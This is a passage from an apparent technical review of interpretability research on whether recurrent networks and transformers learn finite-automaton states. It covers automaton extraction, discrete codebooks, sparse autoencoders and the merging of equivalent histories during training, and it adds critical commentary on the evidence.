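The extracted automaton matched the transformer perfectly on eight of the 16 languages that Zhang, Wei and Sun tested, and the transformer had learned all eight perfectly. The agreement figures are harder to interpret for languages the transformer failed to learn. Zhang, Wei and Sun compare them with the 50% expected from random guessing. Half of the strings belonged to each language, but a transformer that has not learned the language may accept far more or less than half of them. If it accepted 76% of the strings, a one-state automaton that accepted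 everything would agree with it 76% of the time.

In the parity row, the DFA agrees with the transformer far more often than the recurrent network it was extracted from does. The DFA and the recurrent network can then have agreed on only about half of the strings, so the imitation step can't explain why the DFA matches the transformer so well. The transformer may have classified nearly every string the same way, which a very small DFA could match by accident.

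For languages the transformer failed to learn, some of the DFAs had around 30 states, although a DFA for multiples of 3 needs only three. Zhang, Wei and Sun see this as a sign that the transformer memorized sequences. But L* also produces large automata from recurrent networks that make irregular mistakes, so size alone is weak evidence of memorization. Adriaensen and Maene object that the states describe the recurrent network's activations instead of the transformer's. They consider the intermediate network unnecessary, since one can query the transformer directly.

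In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) build the recurrent network by hand instead of training it. For a one-layer transformer, the network reads the keys and values one at a time and updates the total attention weight and the weighted average of the values. This reproduces the attention output exactly, but only for one fixed query. The query depends on the last symbol, so the calculation has to restart with different weights after each new symbol.

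They then propose spectral extraction, which needs only a model's outputs and so could use the transformer's outputs directly. Their version fills a table with one cell for every pair of a history and a continuation, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. They name this exponential growth as the main barrier and have not yet tried the method on real-world transformers.

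### Networks that write down their state

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) can read its own earlier output. To compute the parity of the string 1011, for example, it could write Odd, Odd, Even, Odd. It needs only the previous word and one input symbol to produce each word. The written word works much like the activation of a recurrent network, except that it is already discrete.

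In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied automata in networks modeled on GPT-2, an early language model. In their main task, the network reads a list of even permutations of five objects and writes the combined permutation after each step. The matching automaton has one state and one input symbol for each of the 60 even permutations. This gives 3,600 pairs of a state and a symbol, with 60 pairs leading to each state.

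Activation swaps showed that the transition depends mainly on the MLPs, which transform each position separately, especially those in the late layers at the last position. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. For every neuron, Zhang, Du and colleagues found the 60 pairs for which it contributed most to the output and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that.

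The criterion for assigning a neuron to a state was lenient, requiring 12 of the neuron's 60 pairs to lead to that state, compared with one expected by chance. About 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched a state perfectly.

To measure merging, they compared the sets of active neurons, A and B, for two inputs at the same step:

compression = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, if both inputs lead to the same state

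distinction = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, if they lead to different states

If two inputs that lead to the same state each activate ten neurons and share nine of them, compression is 9/11, or about 0.82. Both measures averaged close to 1 at every step.

These scores are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem. Each state has its own output token, so inputs that lead to the same state also require the same next token, and neurons in the last layers could be grouping inputs by that token alone. In the aaa language, the histories ε and a have the same verdict but belong to different states. A test with such histories could show whether neurons group inputs by state or only by output. The training data also contained the written states, so the network didn't have to discover them.

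The merging may not extend across steps either. Around 80% of the most active neurons in the last layer belonged to the correct state, but these were only about 25% of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang, Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses different neurons at different steps. If so, a history of three symbols and one of eight could reach the same state through different neurons.

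Changing the written states gave clearer evidence that the network uses them. Errors in earlier states had almost no effect, but an error in the latest state reduced accuracy on the next one to 1.7%, as one would expect if the network computes each state from the last one written. Training on data with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the network learned to recover the correct state from its activations at an earlier position.

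The automaton also failed on inputs longer than those used in training. Networks trained on sequences of up to 20 permutations got 99% of sequences entirely right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

### The lifted state hypothesis

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose a way to apply the idea of equivalent histories to language models. They call two inputs equivalent if the model's behavior on a chosen task is the same for both in every context from a chosen set. If the inputs are histories, the contexts are all continuations and the behavior is the verdict, this is continuation equivalence. The hypothesis is that equivalent inputs activate a shared internal component, which they call a lifted state. In their simplified picture, an activation is

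h = Σₖ σ(zₖ · q) φₖ + r.

Here q is the input, zₖ is a filter that determines how strongly q activates component k, φₖ is what that component contributes, and r is everything else.

If two groups of inputs share a component, changing the model's answer for one group should tend to change it for the other. Park and Choi tested this on seven models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models first learned to label multiples of 2 and 5 positive and multiples of 3 negative, from examples without multiples of 4. They generally labeled multiples of 4 positive too. A second stage added examples that labeled multiples of 4 negative to the earlier kinds of examples. Most models learned the exception, but they also became less accurate on the other even numbers, usually more so than on multiples of 5. Giving the examples in the prompt instead of retraining the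 model had a similar effect.

Park and Choi say that this evidence is behavioral and doesn't identify any lifted states inside the models. The difference between the groups also has a simpler explanation. They excluded numbers that belonged to more than one group, so the multiples of 5 all ended in 5, and a model could separate them from multiples of 4 by the last digit. Separating multiples of 4 from other even numbers requires the last two digits. Any learner that generalizes between similar-looking numbers would confuse the even numbers more, with or without a shared component. The formula rules out little, because r can account for whatever the components leave out. A stronger test would be to find a candidate component and change it directly.

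### Large language models

The complete automata described here came from small transformers trained on formal languages. Work on large models has looked for coarser states. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups the steps of written reasoning into clusters and estimates how often each cluster follows another, and *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses k-means to form such clusters from last-layer activations.

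Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of this kind in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they recorded one activation at the end of each sentence of reasoning and compressed it to a few numbers. They then modelled the sequence with a small number of regimes, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next compressed activation. Models trained for reasoning effectively used about five or six regimes on average, and their base versions about three to five. Shuffling the sentences removed the advantage of several regimes over a single linear rule, so the regimes reflect how the reasoning unfolds.

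A regime is much less specific than an abstract state, since solutions to two different problems can be in the same regime even though they should end in different answers. Harrasse and colleagues report a "state-swap" test, but it shuffles the regime labels in their fitted model and leaves the network unchanged. In a separate experiment, they nudged a base model's activations toward transitions typical of the reasoning model, which helped the base model with hard problems it had consistently failed. The fitted dynamics therefore contain something useful, but this experiment doesn't test whether histories in the same regime are interchangeable.

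Other researchers build automata from the actions of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, rather than from their activations. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) records which action directly follows which, and uses the resulting automata to predict failures and next steps. *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model translate raw commands into a small set of symbols, then learns a probabilistic automaton by state merging.

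*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a summary is sufficient. It replaces an agent's full history with a shorter summary, which a learned program updates at every step. In two simulated environments, the agent often performed about as well as before, but how much the summary could omit varied widely by type of task. Performing equally well is a weaker requirement than behaving identically after every continuation.

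Teoh and colleagues also tested their transition function on ordinary text, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from a single activation, the small network predicted the next several activations and drafted a token from each. The full transformer then checked the drafted tokens and accepted an average of 4.6 in a row on Wikipedia text. So one activation can replace the whole cache for a few steps, at least in a model trained for this purpose. The activations are still continuous vectors, and extracting a finite set of states from them would require a further step.

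## Networks with discrete codes and sparse features

Researchers can also obtain abstract states by training a network whose activations take only finitely many values. They tried this with recurrent networks in the early 1990s and much later with transformers. In a newer method, they leave the network unchanged and train a separate dictionary of features to describe its activations.

### Rounding activations during training

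Clusters in an ordinary recurrent network can become indistinct on long strings. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, trained second-order networks on small languages and found clear clusters on strings about as long as the training strings. On much longer strings, the clusters merged in 14 of 15 networks. One network had learned Tomita's fourth language, the strings without 000, from examples of up to 15 symbols. On strings of up to 50 symbols, its activations moved away from the clusters until the states became indistinguishable.

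Rounding the activations after training didn't solve the problem. In one example, accuracy on the training strings fell from 100% to 85%, because the clusters were not near the rounded values. Zeng and colleagues therefore made rounding part of training. Each unit computes a number h between 0 and 1 as usual, but passes on only

D(h) = 0.8 if h ≥ 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise.

A network of such units is a finite automaton, like a fully saturated network, and if it has four units it can have at most 16 different activations.

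Training is difficult because gradient descent adjusts weights according to how small changes affect the error, and a small change in h usually leaves D(h) the same. Zeng and colleagues instead used the gradient of the smooth function that computes h. The journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), suggests that this "pseudo-gradient" could train other networks with threshold units. Many later methods use the closely related straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when computing gradients.

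On Tomita's fourth language, the new network used six rounded activations, which minimization reduced to the correct four states. Training took 30% more passes through the data on average. The states are stable on strings of any length, but a network that has learned the wrong automaton will follow it just as reliably.

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, objected that rigid rounding creates jumps and flat regions in the error, which make training harder. Their system, DOLCE, rounds gradually. It treats each activation h as one of a few true points, or centers, plus some noise, and replaces h with a weighted average of the centers. If all centers are equally likely in advance and have the same noise level σ, the weight of center c is proportional to

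exp(−|h − c|² / 2σ²).

Suppose the centers are 0 and 1 and the activation is 0.4. With σ = 0.5, the weighted average is about 0.40, so the activation barely changes. With σ = 0.1, the average is about 0.00005, which is almost exactly the center at 0. DOLCE reduces σ as the training error falls, so the activations become discrete only once the network performs well. A penalty on the number of centers in use removes unnecessary ones.

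Das and Mozer trained networks on 50 to 150 strings from each Tomita language and tested them on 3,000 others. DOLCE made fewer errors than a plain network, a network with rigid rounding, or one whose activations they clustered after training. They replaced runs that failed to fit the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how often each method fails to train.

### State-regularized networks

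Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to GRUs and LSTMs. After each symbol, the network compares its new activation u with k learned vectors s₁, …, sₖ, called centroids, and replaces u with

h = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on one centroid. Wang and Niepert prove that as τ approaches zero, a network with no other memory becomes a DFA. Their experiments used τ = 1, but the weights still concentrated on single centroids. To extract an automaton, they record the centroid with the largest weight after each symbol and keep the most frequent transitions.

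Wang and Niepert gave GRUs 50 centroids each and recovered the minimal automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 4 and 7. The networks used only as many centroids as the minimal automaton has states, so equivalent histories shared a centroid even though spare centroids were available to separate them. Wang and Niepert left out languages 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU had not reached perfect training accuracy on them within an hour. Both languages require keeping a count modulo two or three over the whole string, so the results provide little evidence about tasks like parity.

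An LSTM has a second vector, the cell, which the centroids do not restrict. When Wang and Niepert trained a state-regularized LSTM on balanced parentheses, it mostly used two centroids, one for accept and one for reject, and kept the nesting depth in the cell. An automaton built from those centroids would omit most of the computation.

This division of labor helped with long strings, especially when the LSTM's gates also took the cell state as input. On palindromes of up to 100 letters, an ordinary LSTM had an error rate of 31%. Either change alone reduced this to about 28%, and both together reduced it to 10.5%. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) later extended the experiments to text categorization.

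### Moore machines from game-playing networks

These methods train a discrete network from the start, which can be difficult for complex tasks. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train good discrete networks for Atari video games this way, so they converted ordinary networks that already played well. Such a network, called a policy, receives a screen image at each step and chooses an action. The conversion has four steps:

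1. Run the policy and record its activations and the vectors it computes from the screen.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each number in the middle layer must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through these discrete codes. If its play gets worse, train it further to match the original policy's action probabilities.
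4. Run the new network, record which code follows which, and minimize the resulting Moore machine. Its outputs are the actions.

A middle layer of 64 numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, but only a tiny fraction of them occur during play. The table gives ranges over four combinations of layer sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score with discrete codes | States before minimization | States after |
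|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced badly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the discrete network never did so and ran out of time.

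The small machines seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In Pong, the screen code alone determined the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory. In Bowling, all screens counted as the same input, so the actions depended only on the time step.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimization had obscured much of what the machines did. They searched the machines before minimization for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the screen. One machine for Bowling had 630 states but only five decision points. One for Boxing had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it followed a fixed sequence of states. After minimization, the Boxing machine had 19 states, all of them decision points.

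Missing transitions probably explain this. These games contain no randomness, so a policy receives nearly the same sequence of screens each time. The Boxing machine had 1,270 different screen codes for its 1,274 states, so most pairs of states had no recorded screen in common. Minimization can merge two such states if they have the same action, because no recorded continuation distinguishes them. The merged machine then has to use the screen to choose between paths that the original machine followed automatically.

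Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the decision points mattered by removing branches one at a time and keeping each change if the score did not fall too far. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In Pong, the only decision had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

By contrast, between 184 and 230 decision points remained in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation. At most of these points, the distance to the ground was the most important input. In randomized versions of the Atari games, different episodes produced largely separate sets of states, and the machines were hard to analyze.

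In Pong, one machine chooses actions from the screen alone and another from the time step alone, and both get a perfect score. When a game always unfolds the same way, either the screen or the time step is enough to choose the next action. Recordings of normal play don't show which one the network relies on, but changing the screen or the activation partway through a game could.

### Exact controllers from gradient descent

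The strongest guarantees so far concern small recurrent networks that act on an external memory. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to control a pointer on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves the pointer. The training data show what an expert program reads and writes and how it moves the pointer, but not its internal states.

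Each network updates its activation by hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, the same kind of update as in a weighted automaton, and uses two more matrices to score the possible symbols and moves. One network learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of at most three digits, then correctly added numbers with 5,000 digits. Another, with 4,335 parameters, learned to simulate Turing machines, a simple model of general-purpose computers, from descriptions written on the grid. After training on 75 examples from five programs with inputs of up to five symbols, it also correctly ran five unseen programs on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

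Passing long tests like these doesn't prove that a network will always be right. Papazov and colleagues construct a faulty 14-state controller that matches the 11-state expert on every addition within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of controllers, an input length up to which testing is enough.

They therefore extracted finite controllers and proved them correct. The first extraction method links activations within distance ε of each other and treats each linked group as a state. If a state has two successors for the same symbol, the method merges them. If merging leads to a contradiction, the method halves ε and starts again.

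The second method uses networks in which every transition is a list of probabilities over next states. Further training penalizes each list by 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.5 for two equal probabilities and 0 when one state has all the probability. Choosing the most likely next state in each list then gives a finite controller.

The eight resulting correctness proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of Turing machines on inputs of any length. Each proof matches the extracted states to phases of the expert program and shows that every step preserves the match. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified them, and a program checked the finite tables of transitions.

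The proofs apply to the original networks only under further conditions. For the first method, no additional run of the network can change the extracted graph. In one case, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which suggests that this condition holds but doesn't prove it.

For the second method, the activation should ideally be 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. The condition is that its total deviation from this ideal never exceeds some ε, on any input and at any step. If μ is the smallest lead that the correct action's score has over any other, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score, the network always acts like the extracted controller when

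μ > ε + 2ρ.

A deviation of 0.1 and rounding errors of 0.001 would be far too small to overturn a lead of 0.9. It is harder to show that the deviation stays small forever. If each transition gives a total probability of 10⁻⁷ to wrong states, each step can increase the deviation by as much as 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the worst case, the deviation would reach 1 after five million steps, but adding two 5,000-digit strings of ones takes about 50 million steps. Longer training reduced the unwanted probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer could represent. This makes errors extremely unlikely in practice but doesn't guarantee correctness for runs of unlimited length.

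### Codebook features

Transformers usually need more than one code at a time. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave transformers tables of learned vectors, called codes. At each table, the transformer does three things:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the current activation and every code.
2. It keeps the k most similar codes.
3. It replaces the activation with the sum of those codes.

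For example, suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With k = 1, the transformer passes on (1, 0), and with k = 2 it passes on (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The activation (6, 2) would give the same results, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

Tamkin and colleagues put these tables after attention heads, MLPs or both, just before the results enter the residual stream. They then fine-tuned the whole network with the straight-through estimator. The residual stream sums codes from many layers, so it can still take a vast number of values.

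They tested the method on a machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and it read sequences of two-digit state numbers one digit at a time. The table gives the share of transitions that were valid in the sequences the transformer generated.

| Where the codes are | Codes kept (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
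| Nowhere | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

In the network with k = 1 at both places, Tamkin and colleagues found codes in the MLPs that each responded to a single state. These codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another shifted the predicted next digits almost entirely to those of the new state. Replacing them in only one layer had a much smaller effect.

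This is good evidence that the network uses the codes, but the network made valid transitions only 63.7% of the time. The task is also a weak test of whether the network merges histories that lead to the same state, because the last two digits identify the current state. In a language such as the set of strings without aaa, the network would have to work out the state.

The codes reduced accuracy less on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters correctly predicted 50.5% of next tokens in Wikipedia articles without codes and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head, which is about what an ordinary model with 160 million parameters achieves. The codes also made the model easy to steer. Football normally came up in 7.5% of its generated texts, but this rose to 95% when Tamkin and colleagues filled the relevant tables with codes for football.

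### Sparse autoencoders

Forcing a network to use discrete codes doesn't guarantee that each code has a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic illustrate this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) with a neuron that can only be on or off. If four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally common and each has a different next token, a neuron that turns on only in A gives an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A neuron that turns on in both A and B gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though their next tokens differ. Bricken and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained networks with very sparse activations.

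They instead left the network unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. An SAE approximates each activation x by

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero or positive. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where x̂ is the approximation and λ sets the importance of the second term, which favors few and weak features. For instance, an SAE with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) could write the activation (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a second term of 7λ. Writing it as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is just as accurate and costs only 5λ.

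Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The MLP had 512 neurons, and the SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. Many of the features had clear meanings, such as Arabic script or base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

However, a feature is not an abstract state, because many features can be active at once, each to a different degree, while an automaton is in one state at a time. Treating each set of active features as a state would not help much, because there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features from 4,096.

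The objective also has no term for what happens after the current activation. In the earlier example, a network stores the length of the history and its parity as two numbers. The lengths vary much more than the parities, so an SAE would lower its loss most by representing length accurately, although only parity affects the output. Features may still reflect differences between futures, but only if those differences appear in the activations.

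There is also no fixed number of features to find, whereas the minimal automaton for a language has a definite number of states. With 512 features, the SAE had one feature for base64 text. With 4,096, it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The digit feature did correspond to a difference in what comes next, because the model's tokenizer combines neighboring digits into one token, so a token made of digits rarely follows another.

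### Features that follow one another

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless found groups of features that resemble small automata. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature responds to words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. Another responds to the underscore and makes a word in capitals more likely, so the two alternate as the model generates the name. A system of four features covers simple HTML, but not what follows tokens such as *href*.

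The features for Chinese come closest to continuation equivalence. The tokenizer gives common characters their own tokens but splits rarer ones into a prefix and a suffix. One feature responds to both complete characters and suffixes, after which the next token can be another complete character or a new prefix. A second responds only to prefixes, after which the next token must be a suffix.

These transitions happen only through the text the model generates. In a one-layer transformer, attention takes only the tokens and their positions as input, so an MLP feature at one position can affect later features only by changing which token comes next. If the text is fixed, switching a feature off leaves all later features the same. The automaton therefore describes a pattern in the generated text, and the features don't carry a state forward as a memory would. Larger dictionaries split the features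 further and make the systems more complicated.

### Codes for whole blocks of activations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues used discrete codes to summarize blocks of activations that span many layers and positions (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025). They trained an autoencoder that compresses each block into a single vector, replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a table, and reconstructs the block from that entry. The entry's index in the table is the block's code.

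They then measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. If two codes are each equally likely to be 1 or 2, the mutual information is one bit when they always match and zero when they are independent. High mutual information between the code for a prompt and the code for later text suggests that the model's activations already contain information about that text. How far ahead this information extended depended on the task. The models also retained information about correct answers they did not give.

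This is a measure of association, and the method doesn't produce an automaton. To build one, a researcher would have to assign a code to each history and check whether the code and the next token determine the next code. Since the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, two histories with the same code could still have different continuations.

### What each method gives up

Methods that train or fine-tune a discrete network describe the new network, and the original may have worked differently even if both give the same outputs. SAEs and block codes describe the original network's activations, but someone still has to find the transitions between states.

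| Method | Network it describes | What becomes discrete | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rounding | Trained with rounding | The whole activation | Harder training |
| DOLCE and state regularization | Trained with soft rounding | The activation, but not an LSTM's cell | Exact states only in the limit |
| Quantized bottlenecks | Converted and often fine-tuned | Activations and inputs | Correct behavior in rare situations |
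| Differentiable exact learning | Small controller with external memory | A separate extracted controller | Needs detailed traces of an expert's actions |
| Codebook features | Fine-tuned transformer | Outputs of attention heads or MLPs | Accuracy, and a single state at a time |
| Sparse autoencoders | Original network | Which features are active, but not how strongly | Transitions and a definite number of states |
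| Block codes | Original network | A summary of many activations | Transitions and fine detail |

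## Whether recurrent networks merge equivalent states

Rounding and codebooks force a network to reuse a limited set of activations. An ordinary recurrent network has no such limit, so whether equivalent histories produce the same activation depends on training. Unlike the minimal automaton, the network can give equivalent histories different activations and still make no errors, but it will make errors if it gives inequivalent histories the same activation.

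In an early study, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that a network could recognize a grammar perfectly while its activations made redundant distinctions, holding information about the whole path through the grammar. *Graded State Machines* (1991) adds that the activations matched the grammar's states when the network had the minimum number of units, so a shortage of units may encourage merging. More recent experiments show that networks with far more units than they need also merge equivalent states.

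### Merging during training on parity

Van Rossem and Saxe followed the process epoch by epoch in a network with 100 ReLU units. They trained it to predict the parity of every string of zeros and ones up to length 10. The weights started small, and training used plain gradient descent on the squared error, without regularization, so nothing in the objective explicitly favored few states. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

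An automaton was extracted from the network at every epoch. Each training string maps to a state, and two strings share a state if the distance between their activations is less than 1% of the activations' standard deviation. The transitions between states follow the network's own update.

At the start, small weights kept the activations close together, so the automaton had only a few states with arbitrary outputs. As the training error fell, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. This tree was a lookup table, with no transitions beyond the longest training strings. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then dropped suddenly, at all tested lengths simultaneously.

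Merrill and Tsilivis also saw the number of states fall when training continued past perfect accuracy. A general shrinking of the activations can't explain these mergers, because the average distance between activations never fell during training.

### Why gradient descent merges activations

Van Rossem and Saxe's proposed explanation depends on continuity, meaning that nearby activations give similar outputs. Suppose two histories have nearby activations and the same target, but the network's output is correct for only one of them. Moving the other activation closer to the first also moves its output closer to the correct value, so gradient descent can reduce the error by pulling the two activations together.

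Their mathematical model treats the two activations as particles that training can move freely. Training can also adjust N smooth functions that map an activation to an output, one for each continuation that follows both histories in the training data. Near the two particles, the model approximates each function by a linear one. One can then solve exactly for the final distance. If the targets differ after any shared continuation, the particles stay apart. If the targets agree after all of them, the particles merge when

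N · G^(n − m) > C.

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of shared continuations in the training data.
- G is the average factor by which the untrained network's update shrinks distances between activations. It is below 1 when the initial weights are small.
- m is the length of the shorter history.
- n is the length of the shortest shared continuation. It is 0 here, because the histories are themselves training strings.
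- C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

When n = 0, the left side is N divided by Gᵐ. More data increases N, and smaller initial weights decrease G, so both make merging more likely. Longer histories have fewer continuations in the data, but when G is small, Gᵐ shrinks faster than N, so the left side still grows. For example, if the data contains all strings up to length 10, two histories of length 2 share 511 continuations, and with G = 0.1 the left side is 51,100. Two histories of length 8 share seven continuations, but the left side is 700 million. If G were above 1/2, N would shrink faster than Gᵐ, and longer histories would be less likely to merge.

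Van Rossem and Saxe tested the predictions by varying the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fit its training strings, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary. Networks with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept the full tree.

A second version of the model may explain why the tree comes first. The network applies the same weights once per symbol, so a training step tends to move the activation after a long history further than the activation after a short one. Two activations that move at different speeds can separate before they merge. In the trained network, this happened more often when the two histories differed greatly in length.

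### Which histories merged

103,460 pairs of activations merged, and the two activations in each pair had the same future outputs. About half of all pairs of training strings differ in parity, so if merging were unrelated to parity, tens of thousands of the merged pairs would have had different future outputs.

Parity is an easy case, however, because two histories are equivalent whenever their current outputs match. A network that merged histories by current output alone would get the same perfect score. In the aaa language, that rule would wrongly merge the empty history with the history a. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on random automata with up to seven states and found similar behavior, which is better evidence that merged histories match in their later outputs as well.

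The merger condition also depends only on continuations in the training data. If the data for the aaa language stopped at length 10, a history of ten b's and a history of nine b's followed by an a would each have only the empty continuation. Both histories are in the language, so the condition would allow them to merge, even though the continuation aa distinguishes them. The network could keep them apart only by using what it had learned from shorter histories.

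Van Rossem and Saxe say that a finite learned automaton is guaranteed to be correct if the training data contains all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. This claim is too strong. Parity's automaton has two states, but a finite machine with redundant states could be right on every string of up to two symbols and wrong on some string of three.

Many equivalent pairs never merged. The training strings form about 1.05 million pairs with the same parity, so if the 103,460 mergers all come from one network, only about a tenth of these pairs merged. Pairs merged only if the shorter history reached a certain length, as the condition predicts. Some pairs above that length never merged, perhaps because their activations were never close enough to affect each other.

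The final automaton therefore had far more than two states, but a standard minimization algorithm reduced it to the parity machine. To work on inputs of every length, the network only had to merge enough states correctly that each transition led to an existing state.

### A transformer trained on subtraction

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96. They counted its distinct attention patterns and hidden activations during training. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. The hidden activations showed no clear merging, and in a similar experiment with modular addition, their number kept rising.

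The counts depend heavily on the cutoff for treating two patterns or activations as the same. Van Rossem and Saxe set it at 1.25 times the largest distance before training. A much larger or smaller cutoff gave either a single state or the maximum number at every point.

The task is also a poor test of continuation equivalence, because each problem has a fixed length and nothing follows it. Attention patterns determine how much weight each position gets, but not what information is stored there. A transformer that gave both numbers equal weight in every problem would have a single attention pattern, even if its hidden activations were different for every problem. The fall in the number of attention patterns is therefore weak evidence about whether transformers merge equivalent histories.

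### Decoding the states of 500 languages

An earlier and broader study, *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019), found signs that networks can merge inequivalent histories. The researchers trained recurrent networks on about 500 random regular languages whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. Each network learned from 1,000 examples to accept or reject strings. The researchers then trained decoders to predict the minimal automaton's state from the network's activation.

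A decoder can assign many different activations to the same state, so redundant states don't necessarily lower its accuracy. Its accuracy falls when the activations of inequivalent histories overlap. The decoders were generally not very accurate, and they did worse on larger automata. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so a more complicated encoding of the states probably doesn't explain the errors.

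They next tried coarser groups of states. At each step, their algorithm merged the two groups that gave the largest gain in decoding accuracy. Any merger makes decoding easier, because the decoder has fewer classes to choose from, so they compared the results with random mergers. The algorithm's mergers gave higher accuracy than random ones, and usually only a few were needed to reach 90%.

Some groups of merged states had a simple interpretation. In a language of simple email addresses, one of the first mergers joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, presumably one before the @ sign and one after it. In a language of dates, the algorithm tended to join states that corresponded to the same position in the string.

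A network that merged two states of a minimal automaton would make mistakes. For example, if its activations were identical before and after the @ sign, it couldn't check whether an email address contains one. The email network that Weiss and colleagues studied made this kind of mistake when it accepted 25.net, though possibly for a different reason.

The networks of Michalenko and colleagues may instead have represented the states differently, but with differences too small for the decoders to learn from the available data. We can't determine this by decoding alone. We would also have to run the network from both states on a continuation that distinguishes them and check whether its outputs differ.

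### Predicting probabilistic automata

Output errors can't always be traced to one kind of failure. In *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2022) tested how well networks predict the next symbol of 798 random binary processes, each generated by a probabilistic automaton with at most four causal states. The networks trained on 2,500 symbols from each process and predicted the next 2,500.

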